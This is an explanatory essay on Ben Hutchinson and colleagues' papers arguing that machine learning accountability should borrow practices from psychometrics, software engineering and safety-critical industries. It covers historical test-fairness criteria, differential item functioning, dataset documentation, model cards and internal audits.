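# Ben Hutchinson on what machine learning accountability can borrow from older disciplines

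## Ben Hutchinson's argument and the terms it uses

Ben Hutchinson is a research scientist at Google who works on the ethics of machine learning, in which programs learn to make predictions from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Since 2018, he and various co-authors have argued that the people who build such programs should borrow working practices from older disciplines. They have drawn on psychometrics (the design and checking of tests of people's abilities and traits), software engineering, and safety-critical industries such as aviation and medical devices, where failure can kill or injure.

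He came to the subject through work on language and products. His first degrees are in linguistics and mathematics, and his doctorate, from the University of Edinburgh, is in natural language processing, the study of how computers can handle human language. According to his Google Research staff profile, *Ben Hutchinson*, he worked for ten years on products such as Maps, Search and Wave before moving into research, and is now in the company's Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology team, where he also advises product teams. He gives talks, including one at Google's 2022 developer conference. Much of his recent work concerns language technology for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. Google's blog post *Research@ Sydney* names him as part of the team behind Aboriginal English Voices, a project with the University of Western Australia.

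### The argument and the papers behind it

Hutchinson argues that machine learning should adopt habits of accountability from older disciplines. A model can help decide who gets a loan or which online comments a moderator sees, yet its builders often cannot explain where its data came from, what they meant it for, or how it will behave outside their own tests. Exam designers, programmers and aircraft makers faced versions of this problem decades ago and developed routine practices in response. They state a purpose before they build, record their decisions and who made them, check the finished product against the stated purpose, and have someone else review the record. Machine learning has mostly developed without these practices.

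Hutchinson has not published that argument as a manifesto. It has to be pieced together from five co-authored papers, three of which he led:

- Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, with Hutchinson sixth of nine authors, proposed that every released model come with a model card, a short public document on its intended uses, test results and limits.
- Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, traced how researchers on educational and employment tests had tried to define fairness since the 1960s, and what became of the attempt.
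- Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, with Hutchinson again sixth of nine, designed an internal audit, meaning a structured review of a system by people inside the organisation that builds it.
- Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, with Hutchinson first of eight, modelled the record-keeping for a dataset on the documents that software engineers write at each stage of a project.
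- Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, with Hutchinson first of five, surveyed 200 research papers and compared what they reported about models with what somebody deploying a model would need to know.

Margaret Mitchell, then also at Google, co-wrote four of the five papers, and Parker Barnes co-wrote three. The position is therefore about as much a research group's as Hutchinson's own. The model card and audit papers are weaker evidence of his own views than the three papers that list him first.

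Hutchinson's argument also draws partly on psychometrics, which is a discipline of measurement rather than engineering. Its practitioners worry about validity, the degree to which a measurement supports the conclusions drawn from it and the uses it is put to. A product can pass every engineering check and still rest on a bad measurement. For example, a police force could document a dataset of arrests immaculately, name an owner for it and keep it up to date, and the arrests might still be a poor measure of crime. Hutchinson and colleagues mention this case in the dataset paper as the sort of question that machine learning practitioners tend to avoid in favour of more tractable ones. In the evaluation paper, Hutchinson and colleagues distinguish construct validity (whether a measurement captures what its makers claim) from consequential validity, which also covers what happens in the world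 when people interpret and use the result. They think consequential validity probably matters more for accountability.

### Accountability in three phases

"Accountability" has a narrower meaning in these papers than in everyday speech, where it often means little more than responsibility. The dataset paper uses an existing definition, on which accountability is "fundamentally about answerability of actors for outcomes". This idea comes from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens described a relationship between an actor and a forum, which might be a parliament, a court or a regulator. The actor must explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

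That gives three phases: information, discussion and consequences. Suppose a city council uses a model to choose which benefit claims to check for fraud. In the information phase, the council discloses where the training examples came from, what it wanted the model to do and who approved it. Discussion begins when an ombudsman asks why claimants from one district are selected so often and demands more figures. Consequences follow if the ombudsman then orders the council to withdraw the model and compensate people. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, which breaks the relationship into the same steps, allows for positive consequences as well as negative ones.

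In this example the actor is the council, not the model. Raji and colleagues say explicitly that an organisation that designs or deploys an algorithm can be held to account, but the algorithm itself cannot, because it is neither a moral nor a legal agent.

The dataset paper deals mainly with information. Hutchinson and colleagues ask who should provide information about a dataset, and what they should provide for the later discussion and consequences to be meaningful. They propose a set of accounts, which are written records of who decided what about the dataset and why. Each account has a named owner, to address what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the problem of many hands, in which nobody in particular answers for a system that dozens of people have worked on. Nissenbaum had also written about liability, which the dataset paper leaves out as beyond its scope. The paper has a short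 passage on audits and reviews, which belong to discussion, and very little on who would impose consequences or how.

Hutchinson and his co-authors call their engineering practices "necessary (but not sufficient)" for accountability. The qualification matters because a company could fill in every document and still answer to nobody. The internal audit involves more discussion, since a dedicated team questions the people building the product and can recommend that they abandon it. But the auditors are employees who report mainly to colleagues, and the organisation under review keeps the power to act on their findings.

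There is still a decent case for starting with information. As Raji and colleagues point out, outside auditors can usually see only a model's outputs, because companies protect training data and intermediate versions as trade secrets. An outsider can discover that a system fails for some group of people but have no way to find out which decision caused it. If nobody wrote the decision down, even a court with full powers to demand documents could not obtain a record of it. Hutchinson's more recent work gives more attention to the other phases. Google Research lists among his publications a 2024 paper with Glen Berman and others, *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation*, which calls for a "governance-first" approach to the social harms of generative AI and questions how much evaluations based on existing lists of harms can reveal.

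### Knowledge-how and knowledge-that

The dataset paper uses an old philosophical distinction to explain why people who collect data should take engineers as their model. Scientists seek knowledge-that, which means establishing that something is true, preferably in general and with an explanation. Engineers seek knowledge-how, which is knowledge of how to reach a specified goal, usually in a particular place and under uncertainty. For example, a metallurgist knows that steel weakens with heat, while a bridge engineer knows how to get a road across a particular river and will accept an approximation if the bridge stands.

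Hutchinson and colleagues treat dataset-building as engineering. People make datasets for purposes, so a dataset should be judged by whether it serves its purpose, and accuracy alone is not enough. For example, a collection of newsreader recordings with perfect transcripts could be an excellent basis for software that captions news broadcasts but a dangerous one for software that transcribes emergency calls, where people shout, cry and speak in many different accents. No one can judge the quality of the recordings until somebody has stated what they will be used for. The dataset paper therefore emphasizes the requirements specification, a document stating what a product must do, written before anyone decides how to build it.

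Hutchinson and colleagues compare asking "Is this a good ML model?" to asking whether something is a good glass, which depends on its use. A parent who wants a toddler to drink without breaking anything needs a different glass from someone pouring wine for the boss. An evaluation with a scientific goal supports beliefs about the world, such as that one learning method generalises better than another. An evaluation with an engineering goal shows whether people can use the model as a means to some end. They use the term "application-centric evaluation" for an evaluation of how a model will work in a particular setting, rather than of how good the learning method is.

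As the papers concede, science and engineering are less distinct than this suggests. Engineering depends on science, modern science depends on engineered instruments and big datasets, and researchers build many datasets to compare learning methods, which is at least partly a scientific aim. One can reply that a telescope is also engineered to serve science, and astronomers still judge it by what they need to see.

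Reuse is a harder problem for the premise, because a dataset with twenty later uses has no single purpose to be judged by. People constantly put old datasets to new uses, and Hutchinson and his coauthors accept in the dataset paper that nobody can predict what those uses will be. They recommend writing down unintended uses alongside intended ones, and testing an existing dataset afresh against the requirements of each new project. That seems sensible, though it moves much of the burden from the maker to the next user. It also suggests that the practical advice doesn't depend on all of the philosophy, since someone who doubts that dataset work is "essentially" engineering can still agree that a dataset should suit the project it is used for.

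### Scores, thresholds and errors

A model learns from training data, a collection of examples for which the right answer (the "ground truth") is already known. Its makers hold some examples back as test data and use them to measure how well the model does on cases it has not seen. Often they split one collection in two, so that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Such test data are called I.I.D., short for "independent and identically distributed". A good result on them shows that the model works on more data of the same kind, but not that it will work in another hospital or in ten years' time.

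Many models give a score rather than a yes or no, and somebody chooses a threshold above which the score counts as a yes. School and job tests work the same way, and Hutchinson and Mitchell base their comparison on this similarity. A test question corresponds to one of a model's input features, a test score is typically a weighted sum of the answers, and an admissions office or employer sets a cut-off.

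Once there is a yes or a no, four outcomes are possible. A true positive is a correct yes and a true negative a correct no. A false positive is a yes that should have been a no, and a false negative is a no that should have been a yes. Two rates built from these outcomes matter most here:

- The true positive rate is the share of real positives that the model finds, or TP / (TP + FN).
- Precision, also known as positive predictive value, is the share of the model's positives that are real, or TP / (TP + FP).

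Suppose an employer scores 100 applicants from 0 to 100 and then, unusually, gives all of them a trial to find out who can do the job. Forty of them can. The table compares two score thresholds.

| | Threshold of 60 | Threshold of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 30 | 20 |
| False positives | 20 | 5 |
| False negatives | 10 | 20 |
| True negatives | 40 | 55 |
| True positive rate | 30 / 40 = 75% | 20 / 40 = 50% |
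| Precision | 30 / 50 = 60% | 20 / 25 = 80% |
| Accuracy (all correct answers) | 70% | 75% |

Both columns use the same scores and differ only in the cut-off. With the higher cut-off, the employer makes fewer bad hires and its accuracy goes up, but it turns away half of the capable applicants instead of a quarter. Which column is better depends on whom one asks. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of surveillance, where the people running a system may care most that it misses nobody, while the people it watches may care most that it does not flag them wrongly. They advise publishing all the error rates and explaining which ones the developers prioritized and why.

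Precision also depends on the share of applicants who can do the job. Suppose that only 16 people in another group of 100 applicants can do it, and that the model, with the threshold still at 60, again finds 75% of the capable people and wrongly passes a third of the rest. That makes 12 true positives and 28 false positives, so precision drops from 60% to 30%. Capable applicants have the same chance of passing in both groups, but an applicant who passes in the second group is only half as likely to be capable. Much of the long dispute over fairness criteria starts from this arithmetic.

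## Historical evidence from educational and employment testing

The dispute over fairness criteria goes back to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Act barred universities and other bodies that received federal money from discriminating by race, colour or national origin. It also barred employers with 15 or more staff from discriminating on those grounds or by religion or sex. People soon asked whether the tests used by colleges and employers broke the new law. Hutchinson and Mitchell trace how testing researchers approached that question over the next 50 years.

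Test questions correspond to a model's input features and test scores to its output, so a formula about test scores can be applied to model scores with little more than a change of symbols. Both tests and models also need a target that stands for the truth, such as later college grades or job success.

### Bias as an error of prediction

In 1966, T. Anne Cleary of the test maker Educational Testing Service (ETS) gave the first quantitative definition of test bias. By this definition, a test is biased for a group if a single regression line that predicts college grades from test scores gives predictions that are consistently too high or too low for the group's members. For example, the line might predict a grade average of 2.5 for anyone who scores 500, while students from one group with that score average 2.9. If the same thing happens all along the scale, the test underpredicts that group's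 grades. Cleary thought the word "unfair" best suited predictions that were too low.

Cleary also applied the definition to students at three state-supported colleges, and found little evidence that the SAT, a college entrance test, was a biased predictor of grades. Larger studies later found that it overpredicted the grades of black students. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that, despite this apparent bias in their favour, the grades may also be biased, and more so than the SAT. Cleary's method cannot detect this because it assumes the grades are unbiased.

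Robert Guion, who studied hiring, wrote in the same year that discrimination is unfair when people with equal probabilities of success in a job have unequal probabilities of getting it. Guion recognised that this definition is hard to apply because nobody can observe a probability of success. An employer sees only whether the people it hired succeeded.

### Conflicting criteria for selection

In 1971, Robert Thorndike argued that fairness depends on how an institution uses test scores. Even if one regression line fits everybody, groups with different success rates can have different rates of wrongful rejection and wrongful acceptance. Thorndike wanted the number of people selected from each group to be proportional to the number who would succeed, so that (TP + FP) / (TP + FN) is the same for every group. In 1973, Nancy Cole proposed equalizing the true positive rate instead, which gives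 capable applicants the same chance of selection in every group. Robert Linn, also in 1973, described but did not recommend a criterion of equal precision, under which the people selected from each group are equally likely to succeed.

Suppose an employer tests 100 applicants from Group A, of whom 50 would succeed in the job. It selects 50 people, 40 of them correctly. In Group B, only 20 of the 100 applicants would succeed, and the employer is considering three cut-offs.

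| | Group A | Group B, low cut-off | Group B, middle cut-off | Group B, high cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 50 | 32 | 20 | 10 |
| Selected correctly | 40 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| True positive rate (Cole) | 40 / 50 = 80% | 16 / 20 = 80% | 12 / 20 = 60% | 8 / 20 = 40% |
| Selected ÷ would succeed (Thorndike) | 50 / 50 = 1 | 32 / 20 = 1.6 | 20 / 20 = 1 | 10 / 20 = 0.5 |
| Precision (Linn) | 40 / 50 = 80% | 16 / 32 = 50% | 12 / 20 = 60% | 8 / 10 = 80% |

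The low cut-off satisfies Cole's criterion, the middle one Thorndike's and the high one Linn's. No single cut-off for Group B satisfies all three, because it would have to select exactly 20 people, 16 of whom would succeed, and only 12 of the 20 best scorers would succeed. To select 16 suitable people among the 20, the employer could wrongly accept only 4 of Group B's 80 unsuitable applicants, or 5%. In Group A it wrongly accepts 10 out of 50, or 20%. The test would have to be far better at screening out unsuitable people in Group B than in Group A.

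Richard Darlington had already shown in 1971 that such criteria conflict in general, by writing them as correlations. Let A be group membership, R the test score and Y later success. Suppose that A and Y have a correlation of 0.2, and R and Y a correlation of 0.5. The four criteria permit different correlations between test score and group:

- Cleary's criterion becomes ρ(AR) = ρ(AY) / ρ(RY), which permits 0.4.
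- Thorndike's becomes ρ(AR) = ρ(AY), which permits 0.2.
- Darlington added ρ(AR) = ρ(AY) × ρ(RY), which permits 0.1. Scores may then differ between groups only as far as success explains the difference.
- Darlington also mentioned a "starkly simple" criterion, ρ(AR) = 0.

With a perfect test, where ρ(RY) = 1, the first three formulas all give 0.2. Otherwise they disagree, unless group and success are uncorrelated. Cleary's criterion oddly allows a less predictive test to show larger differences between groups and still count as fair. If ρ(RY) were only 0.1, its formula would give a correlation of 2, which is impossible.

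In a memorandum for ETS, *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection*, Flaugher (1973) explained the Cleary, Thorndike, Cole and Darlington models in nontechnical language. This suggests that Hutchinson and Mitchell chose the right people.

### Old criteria under modern names

In March 1976, the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to the subject. In its lead article, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered criteria in pairs. One pair requires groups to have equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates. The other requires that groups have equal precision and that the same share of each group's rejected applicants would have failed.

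Machine learning researchers now sort many fairness criteria into three families. Independence means that scores or decisions are unrelated to group membership. Separation means that they are unrelated to group among people with the same true outcome. Sufficiency means that the true outcome is unrelated to group among people with the same score or decision. Hutchinson and Mitchell match the old criteria to these families as follows.

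| Criterion from testing | Modern counterpart | Closeness of match |
|---|---|---|
| Guion (1966) | Individual fairness | Looser version |
| Cleary (1966) | Sufficiency | Same if it holds for all groups and scores and outcomes are jointly normal |
| Thorndike (1971) | None | |
| Darlington (1971), ρ(AR) = ρ(AY) × ρ(RY) | Separation | Same if the variables are jointly normal |
| Darlington (1971), ρ(AR) = 0 | Independence, or demographic parity | Same if the variables are jointly normal |
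| Cole (1973) | Equality of opportunity | Same; a relaxed form of separation |
| Linn (1973) | Predictive parity | Same; a relaxed form of sufficiency |
| Petersen and Novick (1976), true positive and true negative rates | Equalized odds, or separation | Same |
| Petersen and Novick (1976), precision and its converse | Sufficiency | Same |

(One line of their text labels equalized odds "sufficiency", but the formula beside it is the one for separation.)

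Petersen and Novick recommended neither pair. They believed that equal true positive and true negative rates would also require equal success rates, which Hutchinson and Mitchell call a flaw in their reasoning. In the employer example, the true negative rate at the low cut-off is 64 / 80 = 80% in Group B and 40 / 50 = 80% in Group A, so equalized odds holds even though the success rates are 20% and 50%.

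These matches are the firmest part of the historical evidence because anyone can check the algebra. Moritz Hardt and colleagues published the equality of opportunity criterion in 2016, 43 years after Cole. The conflict between criteria also resurfaced that year, in a public argument over COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Reading the older literature could have saved machine learning researchers some work, but by 2018 they had rediscovered much of the mathematics, including the proofs of conflict. The case for borrowing therefore depends more on what they had not rediscovered.

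### What machine learning had overlooked

The most specific gap was differential item functioning (DIF), a difference in how a test question works for people of equal ability who belong to different groups. In symbols, a question shows DIF when, at some level of ability θ,

P(correct | θ, group a) ≠ P(correct | θ, group b).

*Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (Suk and Lyu, 2026) describes a question on a 2019 New York State algebra exam that required pupils to know how many wheels a bicycle and a tricycle have. A pupil still learning English could be good at algebra and get it wrong. The paper also discusses a 1980s SAT mathematics question about basketball, which about 27% more males than females answered correctly. That raw gap does not establish differential item functioning (DIF), since one would first have to compare males and females of the same mathematical ability.

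Test makers often do this by sorting candidates into bands by total score and comparing the groups' answers within each band. Experts then review any question with a marked difference, and may rewrite or drop it. The total score is a convenient stand-in for ability, but it comes from the same test. If every question put one group at the same disadvantage, that group's total scores would fall too, and the comparison would not reveal the disadvantage.

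Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no machine learning equivalent. They suggested comparing input features among people to whom a model gives the same score, using the score in place of ability. For a loan model, this might mean checking how incomes differ between groups with the same predicted chance of repayment. The analogy is loose, however. Every question in an algebra test should measure algebra, so a gap between equally able candidates is suspicious. A loan model's features do not all measure one thing, and two groups with the same chance of repaying may differ in income because one has more savings.

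Testing researchers also disagreed about whether fairness belongs to a test or to its use. Cleary and Darlington thought it belonged to the test. That view makes sense for someone at a testing company, who can improve the questions but may not know which colleges will use the scores or how many places those colleges will have. Thorndike, Cole and Linn took the test as given and looked at what the institution did with it. Hutchinson and Mitchell found that machine learning researchers had mostly left this question implicit or ignored it. For example, developers sometimes train a model to be fair at a default threshold of 0.5, but a customer who changes the threshold can make it unfair.

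Hutchinson and Mitchell also wanted more attention to unfairness and its causes. Testing researchers in the 1960s had looked for sources of bias, but in the 1970s many turned to defining what makes a test fair. Hutchinson and Mitchell think that asking why a model treats groups differently will give developers more to act on than asking what makes a model fair.

Finally, they asked for values to be stated explicitly. Darlington had wanted institutions to specify numerically how much predictive accuracy they would give up for more diversity, and then to choose the test that performed best with that number included. Linn wrote in 1976 that "values are implicit in the models" and that researchers should deal with them openly. A developer who picks equalized odds because a software library offers it also makes a value judgment, but without noticing it.

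### Why the research stalled

Work on quantitative definitions of test fairness more or less stopped after the 1976 special issue. By then researchers had more than a dozen criteria, proofs that several of them conflicted, and no technical way to choose between them. Petersen and Novick thought that models built on group parity could permit the discrimination they were supposed to correct. They proposed maximising expected utility instead, with equal opportunity counted as a social benefit. In 2001 Cole and Michael Zieky called the results of this work "ultimately disappointing" and said that nobody had found a generally agreed way to tell whether a test is fair.

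In 1981, without public debate, the US Employment Service began to rank each candidate only against others of the same ethnic group. This "race-norming" became highly controversial, and Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. An American employer who set different cut-offs for Groups A and B because of their race would break the same law, whichever criterion the employer was trying to satisfy.

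Hutchinson and Mitchell conclude that the research died out as researchers lost touch with social, political and legal needs and became absorbed in identifying fairness unambiguously. They advise machine learning researchers to follow legal and public concerns closely, and warn that technical definitions may have little political support if they stray too far from what the public means by fairness. Their explanation for the decline seems plausible to me, but it rests largely on what a few participants wrote, above all Cole, and they don't compare the research with a field that stayed closer to public opinion and did better.

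Hutchinson and his co-author also presented this history in a *Translation Tutorial* at FAT* 2019, the conference on fairness, accountability and transparency where they published the paper. Class Central lists the session, which they taught with Shira Mitchell, as 84 minutes long. They covered the legal and political motives behind the old criteria, translated the criteria into machine learning notation, and discussed what the testing field's long-term difficulties might mean for their audience.

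### A failed definition and a lasting routine

A sceptic could reasonably argue that this history is more useful as a warning than as a guide. Psychometricians worked on the problem for a decade without solving it, and they still disagree about basics. *Doing Justice to Fairness*, a chapter published by the American Educational Research Association, says that test fairness has no "generally agreed-upon fit" within the topic of validity.

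Many researchers instead turned to individual questions, where a test maker had a score to compare against and could fix the problems it found. DIF analysis is still in use. Suk and Han (2023), in *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, call it an essential component of American standardised tests such as the SAT, ACT and GRE. Small projects use it too. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) describes a test whose developers ran preliminary DIF analyses throughout and prioritised revising questions with problematic results.

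The field also produced the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which guide test makers and have influenced federal and state law, according to the Center for Assessment's *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing*. So psychometrics is more useful as a source of routines than of definitions, which fits Hutchinson's wider argument. However, the bicycle question appeared in 2019, four decades after Janice Scheuneman introduced DIF, so long use of these routines doesn't prove that they succeed.

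### Later views of the parallel

Psychometricians have recently taken up the comparison, and some think Hutchinson and Mitchell drew it too narrowly. Cheng (2026), in *Fairness Issues and Evaluation in Psychometrics and AI/ML*, objects that they matched tests to models only at the last step, where scores become decisions, and so missed construct validity (whether a test measures what its makers claim). Bias can enter earlier, when people choose the questions, give the test or score it. The objection is a little harsh, since DIF concerns the questions themselves, but it does apply to the criteria in the table above, all of which take the scores as given.

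Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, agrees with Cheng about covering the whole process but points out that DIF and equalized odds cannot explain the disparities they detect, even with unlimited data. A gap on the bicycle question might come from vocabulary, from real differences in ability that the matching missed, or from something else that varies between the groups. Suk therefore wants researchers to draw a causal graph and decide which paths from group to answer are legitimate. A path through algebra ability would be legitimate, but a direct path would not. The conclusions depend on how accurate the graph is.

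Suk and Lyu go further by replacing group membership with things that someone could change, such as knowledge of particular English words. This gives test makers a specific change to try, such as adding the number of wheels to the question. It is also close to what Hutchinson and Mitchell recommended in 2018, when they urged researchers to study causes.

Others have applied DIF to machine learning. Suk and Han compare a model's decisions for people who belong to different groups but share a "fair attribute", a characteristic that ought to matter. If a model recommends which pupils should repeat a year, one might compare black and white pupils with the same level of attainment. Suk and Han admit that their criterion can coincide with an existing machine learning criterion, conditional statistical parity. They add ready-made statistical tests and a way to tell whether a group is at a disadvantage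 at every level of attainment or only at some. They later extended the method to combinations of characteristics, such as race and gender, in *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making Using Intersectional Differential Algorithmic Functioning* (2024).

A separate method, *FairTree* (2026), audits models by adapting a psychometric technique that searches for subgroups in which test questions change in difficulty. This work suggests that the gap was real and that people can fill it. But Suk co-wrote much of it, and all of it proposes methods. None of it shows that companies building models routinely check for DIF, as test makers do.

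## The analogy with software and safety engineering

Test makers can look for DIF only once they have questions to check. Hutchinson and his co-authors turned to software engineering for routines that start before anyone has collected data. In the dataset paper, they argue that datasets are a kind of infrastructure and that making them is a kind of engineering.

### Datasets as infrastructure

Infrastructure is a shared resource that other work depends on, such as a road network or a company's data centres, and people notice it mainly when it breaks. Datasets fit this description fairly well, since many teams build on the same few and rarely examine their contents. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, dates from the late 2000s, but researchers did not identify some of its problems until 2019.

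Hutchinson and colleagues blame much of this neglect on the low status of data work. Researchers earn prizes and publications for better learning algorithms, which they compare on benchmark datasets they treat as fixed. Few people gain anything by documenting a dataset, so others take it for granted and value the work behind it even less.

Hutchinson and his coauthors give several reasons besides purpose for calling dataset work engineering. A dataset simplifies reality, as an engineer's model of a bridge does. Its makers must revise it as their goals and the world change, and their choices have political effects. Data workers also share habits with programmers, including the "hacker culture" of moving fast and fixing errors later. These resemblances are loose, since a map or a school curriculum also simplifies reality and needs revision. The comparison with programmers is the most useful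 because they were also tempted to skip documentation but developed standard documents anyway.

Hutchinson and colleagues also apply to data three barriers to accountability that Nissenbaum described for computer systems in 1996. The first is the problem of many hands, which is why each record gets a named owner. With data, some of the people involved may work for a labelling firm or run an unknown website. The second barrier is that products have unintended flaws. To address this, Hutchinson and colleagues recommend writing down the intentions, consulting a wide range of people and treating data as "guilty until proven innocent". The third is that people blame the computer, and they can blame data in the same way. A lender might say that its model only reflects past loans, as if nobody had chosen which loans to include. A record of who chose them, and why, makes that excuse harder to use.

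### Five documents for one dataset

Hutchinson and colleagues propose a document for each of five stages in a dataset's life, each with a counterpart in software development.

| Document | Main question | Owner and others involved |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements specification | Who needs data, for what uses, and what must the data be like? | Requirements owner, with stakeholders and a reviewer |
| Design document | Would an existing dataset do? If not, how will a new one meet the requirements? | Design owner, with subject experts and a reviewer |
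| Implementation diary | What happened during collection, and why did people do it that way? | Implementation owner, with the people who collect and label the data |
| Testing report | Does the dataset meet its requirements, and is it safe to use? | Data scientist, with an adversarial tester |
| Maintenance plan | How will people find and fix errors and out-of-date data? | Maintainer, with a funder and people who report errors or contest the data |

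Suppose a clinic with many elderly patients wants software that transcribes consultations. The practice manager is responsible for the requirements specification. After talking to doctors, nurses and a patients' group, she writes that the dataset must contain 50 hours of speech from people over 70, recorded in ordinary consulting rooms. The template also has a section for unintended uses, so she adds that nobody should use the recordings to screen patients for dementia.

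A speech engineer owns the design document. He first looks at existing collections, but the older speakers in them are reading aloud in quiet studios. He plans new recordings at the clinic and two care homes, using tablet microphones because the doctors will use tablets. Hutchinson and colleagues want teams to settle requirements before they discuss design. In their programming example, the requirement is that a function return a sorted list, and the choice of sorting method is a design decision.

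During collection, one care home drops out after a flu outbreak, and many volunteers tire within 15 minutes. The coordinator records both problems in the implementation diary, along with her reasons for refusing to make up the numbers with people in their sixties. The team stops at 41 hours. Anyone could later count the hours from the audio files, but they could not learn the reasons for the shortfall that way. Hutchinson and colleagues compare this kind of record to the comments programmers leave in their code, which are most useful for explaining why the code is written as it is.

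A data scientist then writes the testing report. The dataset fails the requirement because it is nine hours, or 18%, short. A colleague also does adversarial testing (looking for harms that nobody foresaw) and hears patients' surnames in some recordings. The clinic must now choose whether to pay for nine more hours, restrict the software to younger patients, or have the practice manager lower the requirement and sign the change. The documents make it hard to pass off 41 hours as 50, and they record who made the decision, but they don't settle which option is best.

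The maintenance plan names the person who will afterwards correct transcripts, remove the recordings of patients who withdraw consent, and add speech containing new drug names as they come into use. Hutchinson and colleagues argue that a team cannot afford to create a dataset if it can neither pay to maintain it nor accept the risk of leaving it unmaintained.

### Requirements for data and for code

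The clinic's requirement was easy to test because anybody can count hours, but it left out much of what the clinic wanted. The full 50 hours could have come from a dozen retired teachers, none of whom had ever had a stroke. The practice manager could add requirements for the number of speakers, their accents and their illnesses, but she would need to know in advance which differences affect transcription. The clinic may learn that only by using the software.

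The analogy with software is weakest when it comes to specifying requirements. A programmer can define a sorted list exactly and check any output against that definition, but nobody has an equally exact definition of a representative sample of elderly patients. The patients will also change while the recordings stay the same. Software requirements can be vague too ("easy to use" is a common one), but a dataset's most important requirements are often the vague ones.

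Hutchinson and colleagues would ideally like every test of a dataset to end in a pass or a fail, and they suggest that when this is difficult, the requirements may be unclear. That is sometimes true, but a requirement can also be vague because nobody yet knows enough to make it precise, and an exact number may then give false confidence. Hutchinson and colleagues accept that less definite results are useful, because such results can prompt people to discuss and revise the requirements.

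Faults are also harder to trace to their source. Raji and colleagues note that a model mixes its data so thoroughly that developers cannot isolate the effect of one change. If the clinic's software mishears an 80-year-old, developers may not be able to tell whether the missing nine hours caused the error.

### Model cards and their precedents

The five documents mainly help the people working on a project, while a model card is also for outsiders. Mitchell and colleagues proposed a card of one or two pages, with nine sections covering the model's basic details, intended use, relevant factors, metrics, test data, training data, results, ethical questions, and remaining warnings or advice. "Factors" are the groups of people, instruments and conditions that might affect performance, such as age, camera type or lighting. The card gives separate results for each factor and for combinations of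 them.

The combinations matter because separate totals can hide a problem. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1976 lawsuit in which Black women accused General Motors of discrimination. The court noted that the company had hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white secretaries and the Black employees were men in factory jobs, so Black women had no chance at either kind of job.

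Mitchell and colleagues filled in two example cards. One is for a model that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. According to the card, the model is suitable for uses such as finding cheerful photos but not for judging emotions. Its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The other card is for Perspective API's toxicity model, which scores how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. The training data are proprietary but, according to the card, include comments from sites such as Wikipedia and the New York Times. The first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did considerably better. Mitchell and colleagues think that a card for every release might have helped the developers find such faults sooner.

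"Model Cards for Model Reporting" draws precedents from several industries. Makers of electronic components publish datasheets with test results under different conditions, and food and toys carry warning labels. Car makers began to use crash-test dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Drug trials with only male participants led to overdoses in women, and in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required separate trial results by age, race and gender. These examples support reporting results by group more directly than they support the model card itself. The FDA also had the power to require such results, whereas model cards began as a voluntary proposal.

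The model card paper appeared in October 2018, before the other four papers, so it could not have applied ideas that Hutchinson had already published in them. It is fair to say that he helped write a paper that already drew on older industries, and that he later led more detailed work in the same direction. But the list of authors doesn't show who contributed what, so there is no good basis for crediting him with inventing model cards.

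### The internal audit

Raji and colleagues use model cards as one input to a five-stage internal audit. They illustrate the audit with an invented company that wants its photo booths to take a picture whenever a customer smiles.

1. **Scoping:** the auditors review the booth's purpose, the company's ethical principles and the people it might affect.
2. **Mapping:** they find out who built which part, interview them and begin to list possible failures.
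3. **Artifact collection:** they gather the documents that should exist, such as the model card, and may require the team to write any that are missing.
4. **Testing:** they try to make the system fail, starting with the failures that worry them most.
5. **Reflection:** they compare the results with the principles and agree with the engineers on what to fix.

Raji and colleagues take three practices from aerospace: checklists, traceability (being able to follow a design decision back to a requirement), and failure modes and effects analysis. In that analysis, a team lists the ways a product could fail, works out the effect of each failure, and ranks them by likelihood and severity. In the photo booth example, the model might not recognise an autistic customer's smile, so the booth takes no picture and the customer is left out. If testing shows that this happens often, the team might retrain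 the model or add a manual button. In their other invented case, a tool screens reports of child abuse. A child could die if the tool misses a case, so that failure ranks high even if it is rare.

Medical device makers contributed the idea of a design history file, which holds the evidence that a product matches its intended use. US law requires such design controls, and the intended use affects how strict they are. A tongue depressor needs far less control than a brain implant. Raji and colleagues point out that an image recognition algorithm likewise carries very different risks when it looks for cats and when it looks for tumours. They also borrow from finance the practice of giving auditors free access to people and records throughout the organisation.

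Raji and colleagues report that commercial aviation has about one accident per two million flights. They credit this record to manufacturers, airlines, governments and regulators together, so it is weak evidence that the paperwork would work as well without regulators.

### How developers use model cards

In 2021, Hutchinson and colleagues wrote that the costs and benefits of documenting data needed more empirical study. Several large studies have since examined model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues found cards for 32,111 (43%) of the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. They then searched the cards for keywords to see which sections the writers had filled in.

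| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models with cards |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had trained a model and left out how well it worked or where it might fail. That is a poor result for a document whose main purpose is to help people decide whether to use a model. Software tools had automatically generated about 85% of the environmental sections. This supports the dataset paper's suggestion that record-keeping should be part of the tools people already use.

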